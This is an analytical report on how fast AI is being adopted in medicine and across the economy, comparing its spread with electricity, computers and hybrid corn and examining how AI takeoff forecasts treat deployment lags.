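### Mammograms in Germany and sepsis alerts in Michigan

AI can work well in a routine service that has to coordinate many people. In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 463,094 women screened at 12 sites. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used AI software. The software marked scans that looked normal and raised an alert if a radiologist was about to pass a scan it had rated very suspicious.

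Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% after adjustment (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They didn't call back more women for further tests. The study wasn't randomised, because radiologists chose when to use the software, and some of the researchers worked for its maker. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. Still, this is good evidence that AI helped in ordinary practice. The software also fitted into the existing arrangement of two radiologists. Replacing one of them would save far more labour but would be much harder to agree on.

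Hundreds of hospitals installed Epic's sepsis model before there was much independent evidence about it, and it performed poorly. The model ran inside Epic's records system and scored patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment matters. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan.

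At the tested alert threshold, Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of the alerts were for patients who had sepsis. Given one random patient with sepsis and one without, the model ranked the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%. The model spread easily because it came with software that hospitals already used, which made it easy to install without checking it on local patients.

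### Is adoption ahead of the evidence?

Regulators have authorised AI medical devices faster than evidence for them has accumulated, but use has mostly not outpaced the evidence. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, and only three to studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Searches like this miss trials that don't name the device, and software that only speeds up a measurement may not need a trial that measures deaths. Low use, as measured by claims, also limits the harm an untested device can do.

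AI scribes were in most hospitals that use Epic several months before the first randomised results appeared in late 2025. But two years from launch to a randomised trial is quick by medical standards, and the doctor checks each note the scribe writes.

The gap between use and evidence is widest for chatbots. A systematic review found eleven studies of OpenEvidence by January 2026 (*OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*), and the *JAMA* study measured use but did not test whether the answers were right or patients did better. None of the devices on the FDA's list uses generative AI, and in August 2026 the agency was still asking for comments on how to regulate devices that do (FDA (2026)). In a 2026 commentary for the National Academy of Medicine, Estiri warns against treating deployment as validation or adoption as evidence.

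I agree with him, but the alternative to a chatbot is usually a web search, a textbook or a colleague, and hardly anyone has run outcome trials of those either. Textbooks can be years out of date, as they were on thrombolytic drugs. A chatbot that draws on the latest trials could easily be better. The new risk is that if half the country's doctors consult the same system, they may all make the same mistake.

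Trials often overturn established practices, so at least some of these tools will probably disappoint. Doctors who trained with a chatbot may find it harder to stop using one than doctors who didn't. In the American Medical Association's survey, 70% of doctors were very or somewhat concerned about students and trainees losing skills.

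## Is AI spreading faster than electricity, computers and the internet did?

People have taken up AI faster than they did the personal computer or the internet, and firms are adopting it faster than factories adopted electric motors. But most users rely on it for only a small part of their work, and most firms report no effect on jobs or productivity. By those measures, AI in 2026 looks much like electricity around 1900. AI's rapid improvement is the best reason to think its effects will arrive sooner.

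### How long technologies took to reach each country

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) provides the standard estimate, based on 15 technologies. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and the lag was shorter for newer technologies. In the paper's 2008 draft, the lag falls by 4.3 years for each decade later a technology was invented.

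This lag ends when a technology arrives in a country, which can be long before half the population uses it. Comin and Hobijn inferred the arrival date from the shape of the usage curve. Leaving out the terms for national income, the formula is

y = a + bt + c ln(t − v − D)

Here y is the logarithm of the amount in use in year t, such as tonnes of steamships, v is the year of invention, D is the lag between invention and arrival, and the other letters are constants. The last term rises steeply just after arrival and then flattens. It adds 0.69c to y between 5 and 10 years after arrival but only about 0.10c between 50 and 55 years, so a steep curve implies a recent arrival. For steam and motor ships, which the economists date to a 1788 patent, the method gives arrival dates of 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

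For almost a third of the country-technology pairs, the method gave an arrival date more than ten years before the technology was invented, and Comin and Hobijn dropped those pairs.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) applied a similar method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. The average was 49 years for electricity, 39 for cars, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. Extending the paper's trend line to 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, gives a lag of about eight years. A line through only the technologies invented after 1990 gives about a year and a half, but those are all mobile networks, which the paper measures by how many people live within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone.

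AI's arrival roughly fits this trend. By August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, people in more than 150 countries were using Anthropic's Claude chatbot (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025, *The Anthropic Economic Index report*). AI runs on phones, computers and networks that people already had, so little had to be built first.

The choice of starting date matters as much here as it does for drugs. Fink and colleagues date the electric car to a 1973 prototype and get a lag of 37 years. Dating AI to the perceptron, a neural network from 1958, would give a lag of more than 60 years.

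A technology can also reach every country and still be used much more in some than in others. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the average technology about half as intensively as advanced ones. In the Anthropic data, Singapore's share of Claude use was 4.57 times its share of the world's working-age population, while Nigeria's was 0.2 times. Those figures cover only one company's chatbot, but they look more like the old pattern than like 4G, which developing economies used more intensively than rich ones.

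### Hybrid corn and electric motors

Hybrid corn in the United States shows how a technology spreads after it arrives. The hybrid seed yielded about 15 to 20% more than ordinary seed. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches 1960) describes its spread in each region with three numbers: its start date, speed and ceiling. The speed is the k of the logistic curve, and a speed of 1.00 means hybrid seed went from 12% to 88% of the corn acreage in four years.

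Profit explained much of the variation. A 15% yield gain adds more bushels on good land than on poor land, and farmers in the best corn country switched fastest. In western Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, where yields were low and erratic, hybrids levelled off at 30 to 60% of the acreage. Seed producers also went first to the largest markets. Hybrids reached 10% of the acreage in parts of Iowa in 1936, but not until after 1948 in parts of Alabama and Georgia, largely because nobody had bred a good hybrid for those areas.

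When farmers first tried hybrid corn, hardly any planted only hybrid seed. The share of farmers who had tried it would therefore have been much higher than the share of corn acreage planted with it, and the same gap appears in surveys of AI.

Electric motors spread much more slowly than hybrid corn. Manufacturers probably first used them in 1883, but in 1900 the motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*. Their share was just over 50% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. A logistic curve through the 1900 and 1929 figures has a growth rate (k) of about 0.15 per year, which means the share would take about 30 years to rise from 10% to 90%.

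Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, explains why electrification took so long. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned iron shafts along the length of the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. The first factories to electrify replaced the engine with a motor and kept everything else. Later ones gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. Owners could abandon the shafts, put up lighter single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order the work required only once every machine had its own motor.

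According to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), it rarely paid to scrap a working steam-era plant until the 1920s, and electricity from utilities became much cheaper only after 1914. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. David and Wright attribute part of this surge to a sharp rise in wages when mass immigration from Europe ended, which forced employers to use workers better.

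### Who uses AI, and for how much of their work

Four years after ChatGPT's release, more than a billion people use AI, about an eighth of the world's population. The internet reached a billion users around 2005, about 14 years after the World Wide Web opened to the public.

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, makes the most careful comparison. It measures adoption from each technology's first mass-market product, which for the personal computer is the IBM PC of 1981. Americans' overall use of generative AI grew faster than their use of either the PC or the internet, but their use of it at work grew only about as fast as their use of the PC at work. Chatbots can be free, while the cheapest IBM PC cost more than $1,500, so one would expect AI to spread faster among private users.

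AI use is also infrequent among many of the workers who have adopted it. A 2025 Gallup poll found that 40% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only about 19% used it at least a few times a week and 8% used it daily. Bick and colleagues estimated that workers used generative AI in 1 to 5% of all working hours in late 2024.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or about 4% of a 40-hour week.

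The longest official series on firms' AI use is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% of firms in September 2023 had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and that about 10% had by late 2025. When the bureau began asking about AI in any business function in November 2025, the rate jumped to 17.3%. It was 24.6% by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

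The jump in November 2025 came from a change in wording, so the data before and after it have to be treated separately. Logistic curves through the start and end of each series give nearly the same growth rate, a k of about 0.5 per year. At that rate, adoption takes eight to nine years to go from 10% to 90% of firms and passes 50% around the end of 2028. If only half of firms ever adopt AI, going from 10% to 90% of those eventual adopters takes closer to six and a half years, and adoption is already growing at close to its fastest rate.

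This is three or four times as fast as the electrification of factories, but the comparison overstates AI's relative speed. The electricity figures are shares of power, so a factory with one small electric motor among its steam engines hardly counted, while the AI figures fully count a firm that only asked a chatbot for help with one advertisement last week.

Firms' own plans have been a decent guide to their AI use over the next six months. For late 2025, just over 20% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were, according to TechInformed's report on a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. In 2023, firms had been too optimistic. A dip in the data has been a less reliable sign of a plateau. In September 2025, a widely shared chart of the Census figures appeared to show AI use falling at large companies. Willison (2026) updated the chart in *The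 U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* and found that use among firms with at least 250 employees had risen steadily during 2026, to 40.7%.

### Why the surveys disagree

Estimates of the share of American firms or workers using AI range from under a fifth to more than half, partly because the surveys count different things. The Census Bureau's headline rate gives a café with three staff the same weight as a bank, and most employers are tiny. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, estimates that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that those firms employed 32% of workers.

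Surveys of workers give a higher figure still. In November 2025, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for work, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Even if every employee of the AI-using firms used it, they would make up only 32% of workers. The other users must work for employers that reported no AI use, or for governments and others outside the business survey. Some of them probably use chatbots without the knowledge of the person who answers the survey for their employer.

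| What the figure counts | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI to produce goods or services | About 10% | Late 2025 | Tabarrok |
| US firms using AI in any business function | 18% | November 2025 to January 2026 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| The same, weighted by employees | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US workers using generative AI for work | 41% | November 2025 | Allen |
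| US firms using AI in any business function | 24.6% | September to October 2026 | Kent Applied |
| US firms with at least 250 employees, any function | 40.7% | October 2026 | Willison |
| Firms in four countries, reported by executives | 69% | Published February 2026 | Yotzov and colleagues |

The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) gives another high figure, that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026. This figure appears to come from customers of Ramp, a corporate card company, which are probably younger and more technical than the average firm. The executives' 69% may be high for a similar reason, since a survey of senior executives is likely to include few very small businesses. The Census series is best for tracking change over time, and its employee-weighted version is a better measure of how much of the economy AI could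 affect.

### From 2.5% to 41.3% in a year

AI's abilities have grown much faster than its use. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 41.3%, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026). Two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

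The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, while the Census rate of AI use among firms rose by a little under half in 11 months. No survey could yet show the newest model's effect, because the latest Census figure predates its release.

AI can become worth using quite suddenly as its success rate rises. Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a project, an AI attempt costs $20 and checking the result costs the client $50. A client who tries AI first, and hires the freelancer if it fails, spends on average $70 plus $500 times the chance of failure, so trying AI saves money only if it succeeds more than 14% of the time. The average cost is about $558 at a success rate of 2.5% and $465 at 21%. At 41.3% it is about $364, which is 27% less than the freelancer's fee.

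If Griliches was right that profit sets the speed of adoption, clients like this one had no reason to adopt AI in 2025 and a good reason a year later. A survey taken before AI became profitable for them would then be a poor guide to later adoption. Appel and colleagues found some support for this in businesses' use of Claude through Anthropic's API, where firms seemed to care more about what the model could do than about its price.

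The index probably overstates how much ordinary work AI could take over. A freelance project starts with a written brief and ends with a product the client can inspect, whereas much of what employees do depends on information nobody has written down. Appel and colleagues suggest that some firms will need to do costly work on their data before AI can use it. Checking can also cost far more than $50 if a mistake is hard to see, as it often is in medicine.

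### Jobs and productivity

Few firms report that AI has changed how many people they employ. When the Census Bureau asked in the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% of the firms that answered said AI had increased their employment over the previous six months and 2.6% said it had reduced it. When it asked again two years later, the shares were 2.3% and 2.0%, with 95.7% reporting no change. Tabarrok concludes that AI's effect on jobs has been benign so far. In the executives' survey, nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years.

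These answers can miss jobs that firms would have created without AI. A company that planned to hire ten people and hired none can truthfully report that its headcount didn't change. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026), the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that America had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from people never being hired, and the researchers name AI as a possible cause.

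That explanation doesn't fit the timing well, because the decline began in the spring of 2023, when fewer than one firm in 25 was using AI to produce anything. Interest rates had risen steeply over the previous year, and many technology companies were shrinking after hiring heavily during the pandemic. AI could still account for a growing part of the gap since then, but we can't separate its effect from the other causes using a single trend line.

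Counts of layoffs have the opposite weakness, because they rely on the reasons that companies give. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or discharge well over a million people in a typical month. Some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, since it sounds better than weak sales, and others may prefer not to mention it. Goldman also estimates that data-centre construction has added 319,000 jobs above trend. AI's net effect on employment could therefore be positive for now, though people laid off from jobs such as copywriting are unlikely to move into construction.

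On average, executives predicted that AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the following three years, or less than half a percentage point a year, and cut employment by 0.7%. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. These forecasts were made in early 2026 or earlier, when the best AI agents could do far fewer freelance projects than they can now.

### Will AI take as long as the electric motor?

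The number of people using AI has grown faster than the number using earlier technologies did, but comparing user numbers overstates how quickly AI has spread through the economy. AI's share of work and its effect on output are closer to the pattern of electricity, in which factories bought motors for decades before productivity jumped. AI's share of work has still grown faster, reaching a few per cent of working hours within about two years of ChatGPT's release, while electric motors took 17 years to reach a similar share of factory power. However, this comparison is rough, because hours in which somebody consulted a chatbot are a much looser measure of use than horsepower.

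Most firms now attach AI to existing routines, much as the first electrified mills did with motors. For example, a doctor might use it to finish notes sooner but see about as many patients as before. If the large gains require reorganisation, AI's economic effect could take a decade or two to appear, however quickly people start using it.

The comparison with electricity is weakest where AI can do a whole job. Factory owners had to wait until it was worth replacing a building, and someone had to design the new one. A firm that already buys translation or web design from freelancers can now send the same brief to an AI agent without changing anything else. Unlike electric motors, AI can also do some of the reorganising, such as cleaning up a company's data or rewriting its old software. The first large effects should therefore appear in work that firms already contract out, and in AI companies,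 which use their own models to write most of their code.

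## How do takeoff forecasts treat adoption lags?

Most forecasts of a fast AI takeoff leave out adoption lags or add them at the end as a small correction, while forecasts of slow change depend on them almost entirely. The two sides disagree partly because takeoff models mostly predict what AI systems will be able to do, and sceptics predict when the economy will have changed. They also disagree about whether very capable AI would shorten the lags, which is harder to resolve.

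### Two arguments for slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they attribute this pace mainly to a loop between building a product and using it. Developers learn how a product fails by watching people use it, and where failures are dangerous, they can expand its use only slowly. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human within hours because it could play against itself and losing did no harm. Self-driving cars also improve by driving, collecting data and driving again, but that has taken more than two decades because a car that is still learning can kill someone.

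"AI as Normal Technology" uses Epic's sepsis model as an example. The developers trained it partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. The model did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it was supposed to warn doctors before they had thought of antibiotics.

Narayanan and Kapoor also collected about 50 cases in which organisations use software to predict how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of this software uses simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none of it uses the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. They attribute this mainly to safety concerns. Another reason may be that, with only a few dozen facts about each person, a simple model often predicts about as well as a complicated one, so there is little to gain from switching.

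Their boldest claim is that the argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. This claim depends on their view that benefits and risks come mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it. That view is plausible for a hospital tool but less so for an AI company, which can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends.

One argument in the economist Tyler Cowen's *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025) would apply even after every willing organisation had adopted AI. Cowen points out that when one sector becomes more productive, its products get cheaper and people spend a larger share of their income on everything else. The slow sectors, which he identifies as government and the industries it subsidises, therefore come to dominate the economy. Economists call this effect the Baumol cost disease.

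This effect can be strong. Suppose AI makes 40% of the economy's work ten times as productive and leaves the other 60% unchanged, and people want the same mix of goods as before. Producing the old output now takes 0.60 + 0.04 = 0.64 of the labour, so total output can rise by 56%. The unchanged sectors then account for 0.60 / 0.64, or 94%, of all work. Even if AI's 40% needed no labour at all, output would rise by only 67%. The gain would be larger if people shifted their spending towards the goods that became cheaper.

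Cowen also expects people to become the weakest members of teams that include AI, and argues that the weakest member often sets the pace. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, he writes, the constraint would be how quickly the FDA approved them. Data on drug development times support his general point, but they show that testing in patients takes far longer than regulatory review, so a much faster FDA would leave most of the delay in place.

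He guesses that AI will raise annual economic growth by half a percentage point, which would make the economy about 16% larger after 30 years than it would have been otherwise. His estimate does not rest on doubts about the technology, and he expects AI to spread faster than electricity did.

### Deployment in the takeoff models

Davidson's model remains the clearest guide to what a deployment lag would change, though its inputs date from 2023. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) guessed that training an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one able to do a fifth of them. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. In his simulations, the world took a median of 2.9 years to close that gap.

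Davidson's simulation has no lag between developing AI and deploying it. A lag would matter even though he is forecasting what AI can do rather than its economic effect, because deployed AI speeds up its own improvement in his model. It does research on chips and software, and it raises output, which pays for larger training runs. With his best-guess inputs, takeoff lasts about five years if AI takes over each task as soon as it can, and about twelve if it never takes over any. If deployment is slow, takeoff should therefore last between five and twelve years. Davidson expects it to be near the low end, because AI research and chip production involve no customers who need reassuring and face fewer regulations.

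He then adjusted the results by judgement. He lengthened takeoff by roughly 30%, partly to account for lags in deploying AI and moving workers to new tasks. He also raised the probability of a takeoff of under a year by about ten percentage points, mostly because AI's abilities might jump suddenly. The two adjustments nearly cancelled out at the median, which stayed at about three years, but the 90th percentile rose from 12.5 years to 20.

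Davidson warns that the model's growth figures are too high because of adoption lags. In the last year before AI can do all cognitive work, the simulated world economy is doubling every 0.7 years. He also thinks lags shrink the gap between AI adding $10 trillion a year to world output and AI that could overpower humanity, and that the dangerous system might even come first.

The forecast behind AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, has no term for users outside the AI company. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) start from a "superhuman coder", which they assume exists in March 2027. For each later milestone, they estimate how long human researchers would need to reach it with a fixed supply of computing power, then divide by how much AI speeds up the research. Humans alone would probably need about four years to get from the superhuman coder to a superhuman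 AI researcher. With AI making progress 5 times as fast at the start of that step and 25 times as fast at the end, it takes about 0.3 years. The whole path to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best human at every cognitive task, takes about a year at the median, with an 80% interval of a few months to more than 70 years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland left new computing power out of their forecast partly because a better chip design takes a long time to manufacture at scale, whereas an improved algorithm can go into the next model almost at once. Their forecast covers algorithmic progress, the part of AI development with the shortest delays, so slow adoption elsewhere, such as that caused by a hospital's purchasing rules, could not change it.

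Later revisions moved the forecast date of full coding automation first later, then earlier. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), from the group behind AI 2027, put it three to five years later than the earlier model, largely because the group expected less help from AI before that point. By spring 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

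The group's next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), estimates that AI has progressed at 70–90% of the pace in the scenario. Its forecasts now leave out political and institutional delays and describe what would happen if AI were developed as fast as is technically feasible, so a government slowing AI down would not count as a forecasting error. Earlier documents had implied that the forecasts were adjusted for such delays, but some forecasters had left them out. The revised forecasting model adds one technical lag, the time needed to retrain an AI model before an improved algorithm is of any use, which makes takeoff somewhat slower.

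The revised forecast uses adoption mainly as evidence of what AI can do. One of its three methods for estimating when the automated coder will arrive extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which depends on how much customers use its models. Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, and the forecasters expect that to slow to five- to sevenfold. If customers lagged far behind what the models can do, revenue would understate AI's abilities and the method would give too late a date.

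Slow adoption could also slow AI itself by limiting revenue. In one scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI*, companies need years for customisation, security reviews and staff training, the promised transformation doesn't arrive, and investors stop paying for huge AI training facilities. So far, tenfold revenue growth is hard to reconcile with that scenario.

*GATE* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, models the whole economy. More computing power lets AI do more tasks, which raises output, and the world invests some of the extra output in more computing power. The frictions are mostly physical, since adding chips or machines quickly costs disproportionately more. Users can also switch on an assumption that workers who lose a task to AI never move to another one. But one benevolent planner makes every investment decision for the world, so the model leaves out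 delays caused by hesitant managers or purchasing committees. Epoch's researchers say they may later add features such as rules that might protect the work of lawyers and judges.

Without adoption delays, Epoch AI's model produces extraordinary growth. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, world output still grows 12% a year when AI does 40% of tasks, even with all three of the model's optional brakes on growth. In the default scenario, growth reaches 23% in 2027, according to Empiricrafting's podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. That date is almost certainly wrong, since 2027 is about to begin and world growth is still near 3%. Epoch AI does not present the model's output as its own forecast. The model is more useful for showing what would happen if organisations adopted AI as soon as it paid to do so.

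| Forecast | What it predicts | Treatment of deployment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Time from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all | No lag in the model; roughly 30% added by judgement | About 3 years (median) |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Time from superhuman coder to superintelligence | Omitted | About 1 year (median) |
| *GATE* | World output as AI takes over tasks | Costs of building quickly; optional limit on workers changing tasks | 12% annual growth at 40% of tasks, with all brakes on |
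| Cowen | Economic growth | Lasting bottleneck | 0.5 points a year |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Effects on the economy and society | Main source of delay | Decades |

### What reviewers and expert panels make of it

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, identifies three questions that divide forecasters: whether current methods can reach human-level AI, how fast abilities would grow afterwards, and how fast the technology would diffuse. (Language models wrote most of the draft, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.) The review separates the date when a capability first exists from the dates when people use it widely and when society changes measurably. Someone who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and someone who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. A review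 of job forecasts by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, also lists the pace of diffusion among the reasons the forecasts diverge so much.

Sarma and colleagues think the diffusion question will be unusually hard to settle by watching the data. If AI shows no effect on national productivity, it may be spreading slowly or matter little, or firms may be in the early, expensive stage of reorganising, as factories were before the 1920s.

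Expert surveys provide less information about adoption than they appear to. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated when machines could do every job, not when employers would use them. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap therefore doesn't measure an expected adoption lag. Sarma and colleagues describe the later date as requiring deployment, but elsewhere in their review they treat the gap as an effect of wording.

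The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel more directly about AI's effects. The median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040, which is consistent with a delay of decades, like electricity's, or a much shorter one.

### Can capable AI shorten its own lag?

The main reply to the lag argument is that AI, unlike earlier technologies, might adapt itself to the job. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this with the electric motor, which factory owners had to rebuild around. A sufficiently capable system could read an organisation's old records, write the missing software and train the staff. Start-ups, lightly regulated countries or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, could also take business from cautious organisations. Sarma and colleagues add that commercial and geopolitical rivalry would make delay more damaging.

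Some critics of Narayanan and Kapoor accept that adoption lags. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, says the labour market will probably still be recognisable in 2035. But it argues that social media, search engines and smartphones, which spread within years, are better comparisons than electricity and computers. It also argues that slow adoption is a fact about institutions, not about AI. This is a fair objection to inferring from slow adoption that AI is unimportant, but it doesn't help forecast economic effects, which depend largely on what institutions do.

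The evidence from 2026 supports the claim that AI can do integration work best in software. In a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. A later METR study found speed-ups of 4% to 20%, which METR considers too low because enthusiasts were less willing to take part. In April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated an average fourfold speed-up. They work with some of the best models and may be biased in the models' favour, so the true speed-up for most programmers is probably between 1.04 and 4 times. Even the low figure is a clear change from the earlier slowdown.

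Much of the work of integrating AI into a hospital is organisational. AI can draft a new booking template in minutes, but doctors and administrators still have to agree to it. AI scribes have saved American doctors some time but led to very few extra appointments, and better scribes would not add many more unless somebody also reorganised the schedule.

The evidence on whether newcomers bypass old institutions is mixed. OpenEvidence reached American doctors without seeking approval from hospital committees, so a new product can reach people inside an institution without going through it. Replacing the hospital itself would require a licence, insurers willing to pay and someone who could be held legally liable. So far, large American firms are ahead of small ones in adopting AI.

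Nonprofit hospitals have adopted AI scribes much faster than for-profit ones, although rivalry should push profit-seeking hospitals to adopt them first. Most executives still report no effect of AI on productivity, so firms that wait have probably lost little. Rivalry between countries has also had less effect than the AI 2027 forecasters expected. Their scenario had China consolidating its AI projects by mid-2026, and they now judge that this hasn't happened.

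This evidence doesn't refute the reply, which is mostly about systems far more capable than those of 2026. But it does suggest that delays from writing code, cleaning data and connecting systems would shrink first, while delays from liability, licensing and getting staff to agree would take longer to shrink.

Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about adoption have held up better than their predictions about AI's abilities. One of their predictions about ability was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) covers a contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus, in which ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in the spring of 2025. On that evidence the prediction is still true, but probably not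 for much longer.

### Three years after a capability exists

The logistic formula shows how much the assumed lag matters. Take a slow case in which uptake reaches 50% ten years after a capability first exists, and rises from 10% to 90% over 15 years. The steepness k is 4.39 / 15 = 0.293 per year, so after three years uptake is

S(3) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.293 × (3 − 10))) = 1 / (1 + 7.8) ≈ 11%

In a fast case with a midpoint of two years and a rise of three years, k is 4.39 / 3 = 1.46, and uptake after three years is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.46 × 1)), or about 81%. Two forecasters who agree about what AI can do could disagree this much about how many people are using it.

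The middle column of the table uses the growth rate for American firms in the Census Bureau's survey. It counts from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, puts the midpoint six years later, and covers any AI use, however slight.

| Years after the start | Slow case | AI use among US firms | Fast case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 8% | 19% |
| 3 | 11% | 18% | 81% |
| 5 | 19% | 38% | 99% |
| 10 | 50% | 88% | Over 99% |

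The fast curve is the slow curve sped up five times. Both start at about 5% on day one, which is high for something that has just become available. The slow case is not especially slow by medical standards. It passes 50% after 10 years, while Balas and Boren's nine procedures took an average of 15.6, and CT screening for lung cancer had reached only 24.5% of eligible Americans after 13.

A real economy contains both cases. If half of all potential uses follow the slow curve and half the fast one, total uptake is 13% after one year and 46% after three. A single logistic curve fitted to those two points would give 84% after five years, but the true figure would be 59%, because the fast half would be nearly finished and the slow half would have barely begun. Uptake of hepatitis C treatment in Australia slowed similarly once doctors had cured the patients they already knew about.

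The formula also assumes that the product stays the same while it spreads, but AI changes. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is how long the task takes a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

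Suppose a hospital takes 18 months to choose, approve and install an AI system. If the recent trend continued, the length of tasks the best public models can do would double five times in that period, from 27 hours to about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work. That is a 32-fold increase. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, which Sarma and colleagues cite, the increase would be only about sixfold.

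A hospital that buys a fixed version of an AI model would therefore install something long out of date. If it bought access to the current model instead, its doctors would be using a system its committee had never tested. Rapid improvement also gives buyers a reason to wait, since the work of fitting this year's model into the hospital may be wasted if next year's is easier to fit in, so faster progress could lengthen some lags.

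A time horizon doesn't show whether a model is ready for hospital use, because it measures the length of tasks that the model completes only half the time. A hospital can't use a system that fails that often. METR's 27-hour figure also comes from tasks with checkable answers, which many clinical decisions don't have.

### What medical lags can and cannot supply

Medical lags can supply a starting estimate for AI in sectors where a regulator has to approve it and many people have to change how they work. Proven practices took 8 to 45 years to reach half of eligible patients in Balas and Boren's data, and 13 to 21 years in Khan and colleagues' sample of cancer practices. The AI check for diabetic eye disease has also spread slowly, reaching fewer than 5% of diabetic patients about six years after its main trial. For a system meant to replace one of the two radiologists who read a mammogram,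 a reasonable first guess is 10 to 20 years from convincing evidence to adoption by half of screening programmes. The estimate should be shorter if one person can decide to adopt the system, and longer if the existing method already works well.

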